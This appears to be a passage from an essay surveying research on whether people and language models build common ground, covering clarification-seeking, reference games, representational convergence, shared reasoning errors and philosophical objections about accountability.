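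People can learn what to expect from models. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to distinguish articles written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro from articles written by humans. People who rarely used such models did little better than guessing. A majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article in 300. Recognising a model's style is easier than knowing when it will be wrong, but the result shows that people become more familiar with models by using them. Developers replace their models every few months, whereas people usually change gradually, so some of what a user has learned about a model soon goes out of date.

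### Building common ground in conversation

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues took transcripts of people teaching, persuading and comforting each other. They cut each transcript off before one person's turn and had a model, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, write the turn instead. They counted how often the models and the people grounded the conversation by asking for clarification, acknowledging what the other had said, or asking a follow-up question. The models did these things about three quarters less often than the people.

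In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues examined logs of real conversations with assistants. The models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to follow up. Conversations in which grounding failed early were more likely to break down later. When a user types "write a speech for my brother's wedding", the model tends to write a complete speech with invented details about the brother, whereas a friend would ask what he was like.

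In Shaikh's first study, further training on people's preferences between answers made the models ask and acknowledge less. This suggests that the problem comes from how developers train assistants, rather than from the models' lack of a history in which wrong guesses caused offence. Raters usually compare single replies, and a finished speech looks more helpful than a question about the brother.

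If that is the cause, different training should help, and it does. In *CollabLLM*, Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to estimate how well a conversation would turn out several turns later, and rewarded a model based on those estimates. In a study with 201 people, the retrained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. The retraining gave the model no ancestry or childhood in common with people. A defender of the historical premise could call the practice with simulated users a history, but the people in the study did not share it.

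Models also differ from people in reference games, like the one in which students came to name tangrams in a few words. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi (2024) had models that handle both pictures and text play the same kind of repeated game. The better models could follow a partner's shortened descriptions, but they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers pressed them to in the instructions. Hua, Artzi and a colleague reported in 2025 that training models on examples of people forming such conventions made the models much better at forming them.

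Models and live human partners don't yet communicate as easily as pairs of people do. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Peter Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of person and model as director and matcher, over four rounds with pictures of objects that had no obvious names. They found that the models couldn't produce and interpret descriptions with a partner well enough to communicate smoothly.

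Language models can have trouble when a user explains a task over several turns. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. The models' performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. They tended to guess at a full answer too early and then stick to it. The users were simulated, and real users might have objected sooner. Still, the models had all the common ground in the conversation by the end, so their difficulty was in using it.

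### Whether people and models share a picture of the world

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks trained on different data are coming to represent the world in the same way. Their reasons resemble Minsky's for expecting aliens to know how to count. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one well, larger networks are better at finding those ways, and training favours simple solutions. If pictures and sentences both come from one world, networks trained on either should learn to represent it similarly.

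To test this, they compared models that process images with models that process text. A network represents each picture or caption as a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. The positions themselves can't be compared, because each network has its own map. But one can ask whether the same things are neighbours on both maps:

1. Take about a thousand pictures with captions.
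2. For each picture, find its ten nearest neighbours in the image model.
3. For its caption, find the ten nearest neighbours in the language model.
4. Count how many of the ten belong to the same items, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

alignment = average of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

If six of the ten neighbours of a photograph of a harbour are the same on both maps, the photograph scores 0.6. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher with the image models, but the best scores were only about 0.16. That is far above the 0.01 or so expected from two unrelated maps, but still far from agreement. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether to call it strong or weak.

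Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of convergence between models that process only text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, they learned to translate one model's positions into another's without any matched pairs of sentences to start from. This was a little like Quine's translator learning a language without seeing the rabbit, and it could work only if the two models arranged sentences in much the same way. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores partly for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall shape largely disappeared, though the agreement about which things are neighbours remained.

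The remaining agreement between the networks may arise because they have learned the structure of the world, or because engineers built them in similar ways and trained them on what people chose to photograph and write down. The second explanation would be a sort of shared cultural history. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that engineers' habits may play a part.

Most of these studies compare networks with one another, but Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared networks with people by collecting ratings of about 4,400 words from both. The models, which included GPT-4, gave ratings close to people's on qualities such as how pleasant a word is. The ratings agreed less on what a thing looks or smells like, and least on which parts of the body people use with it. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual ratings. Clark would have predicted this from his skiers,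 and it suggests that the body matters somewhat but isn't indispensable.

Agreeing about what comes next doesn't guarantee a shared model of the world either. In another study from 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in New York until it could give valid directions nearly every time, so a New Yorker would have agreed with almost every turn. But when they reconstructed the street map its directions implied, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. When they closed one percent of the streets, its accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to 67 percent.

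### Making the same mistakes

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked whether people reason from the orderly world-models that critics say machines lack. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories to complete. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove.

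People were right 71 percent of the time overall, but small changes that shouldn't have mattered made a large difference. When coffee was on the table, 79 percent correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than one percent said the same about stew. People were also better at working out directions for someone standing north of Chicago than north of a painting. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes.

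The models made mistakes similar to people's. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, was right 61 percent of the time and did worst on much the same kinds of question as people (a correlation of .89 across question types). The researchers then switched off parts of the models. Some parts responded mainly to what a story was about, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to its abstract structure, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind weakened the resemblance to people far more than switching off the second. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

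This evidence is direct for models, because researchers switched off parts of them, but for people it rests on how similar their answers were to the models'. Some of the apparent errors may also be sensible inferences. A reader who hears that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably suppose that he means to heat the stew, since the story would otherwise have little reason to mention the stove. If so, people and models share a sense of how stories usually go, which models could well have learned from text.

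The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 percent right, but their answers resembled people's less because they avoided mistakes that people make. Getting better at describing the world can therefore make a model less like its users, and may make it harder for them to predict, as Vafa found when people trusted GPT-4 with the wrong questions. However, a model unlike people can still have a good account of how people make mistakes.

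A shared model of the world might not amount to understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Somebody runs it with 641 and notices that one domino never falls. An observer with a perfect model of the dominoes can say that none of its neighbours fell, and trace this back to the start, but the more useful explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the observer's model, but Gupta and Pruthi think that a notion of world model broad enough to cover every such insight would explain very little. Two agents could therefore agree about every domino even if only one of them knew that the network tests for primes.

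### Whether the common ground is only apparent

*AI and World Models* argues that people and language models never have common ground, however well they seem to converse. Common ground consists of facts, such as that it is dawn, that Fred is coming, or that the speakers are playing chess and both want to win. These facts remain stable during a conversation, and the speakers' versions of them continue to match. According to the paper, a language model has only patterns of words.

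The paper gives two reasons why models seem to share common ground with people. Models learned from vast numbers of conversations between people who did have common ground, so they reproduce the word patterns that it produces. People also readily attribute a mind to anything that talks to them, so they assume the model shares their common ground. But a model may switch from one set of assumptions to another in the middle of a sentence if the words fit. The paper also attributes models' false statements to this lack of common ground. Two people discussing history take it for granted that they should stick to the truth, but a model doesn't make that assumption.

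The first reason explains where a model's habits came from, but it doesn't show what the model lacks. Children also learn to converse from people who already have common ground. The test is whether the learner ends up keeping track of the facts, as the networks trained on board games kept track of the pieces. On the paper's view, nothing goes on inside a language model except digital electronics. That is true in the same sense that nothing goes on inside a brain except electrochemistry, and people still have common ground.

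Parts of the objection can be tested. The paper claims that a language model can recite the rules of chess but can't finish a game while obeying them. In August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. But in an earlier round, the Chinese model Kimi K2 lost all its games because it kept failing to find legal moves, so the claim was true of only some models. Laban's results support the paper's broader complaint, since models that perform much worse when instructions arrive in pieces aren't keeping a stable record of what the user wants. But this is a matter of degree, and CollabLLM shows that models can improve.

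The paper also argues that common ground has to run on conventional software, because nobody can prove that a neural network will keep its facts stable. That condition is too strict, because people have common ground with their friends without being able to prove this about them. Engineers may well want such a proof before they trust a system with anything dangerous.

### Whether a partner must be able to make commitments

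Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes an objection that no improvement in the models could meet. He accepts that people and models communicate, in the sense that a person can take up a model's words, interpret them and act on them. He denies that the model is a party to the conversation in the way the person is. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom language is a practice of giving and asking for reasons. The argument runs as follows:

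1. To assert something is to take on a commitment, which others may challenge and ask you to justify.
2. To understand an assertion is to keep track of what the speaker is now committed to and entitled to say.
3. Only someone whom others can hold to account, and who bears the consequences, can have commitments.
4. A language model isn't in that position, so the person does all of this work alone.

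Fenoglio describes the imbalance between people and models by three conditions: only people enforce what counts as correct, only people are accountable for what follows, and a model's output has no standing until people take it up. More capable models don't change these conditions, but they make people more likely to forget them.

A case against Air Canada fits the condition about accountability well. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. When he claimed the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had said, and made it pay.

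The other two conditions do less to distinguish models from people. When a model points out that a user's figures don't add up, the user decides whether to accept the correction, just as she would if a colleague had pointed it out. A colleague's letter also has no standing if nobody reads it. The argument therefore has to depend on accountability, because people can hold a colleague responsible but not a model.

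However, understanding doesn't always come with accountability. A four-year-old promises to feed the cat and forgets. Her father would never have relied on her to do it, and he feeds the cat himself, but they understood each other when she promised. Fenoglio could reply that the father will also remind her of her promise and be a little disappointed, and that this is how children come to have commitments. That seems right, but it means that people treat her as a partner before she fully qualifies, so her standing is partly something they give her.

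Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, and rules out only that a system could gain it through its own abilities. His objection then has little to do with shared history, since people could in principle give a new machine a position they had refused to one that had worked in the same café for thirty years.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no experiment with a model could refute him: "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that groups of language models, talking in pairs, settled on shared names without being told which to use. Fenoglio replied that these are stable patterns and become norms only if people treat them as norms. His claim is constitutive, like Fuchs's, but evidence about human practice could still bear on it, for example if courts or customers began to hold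 a system itself to what it had said.

The objection matters in practice for the woman in the café. If she says "the usual, please" and the chatbot sends coffee by mistake, she can correct it, and it may get every later order right. But if it has also charged her twice, she will have to speak to the manager.
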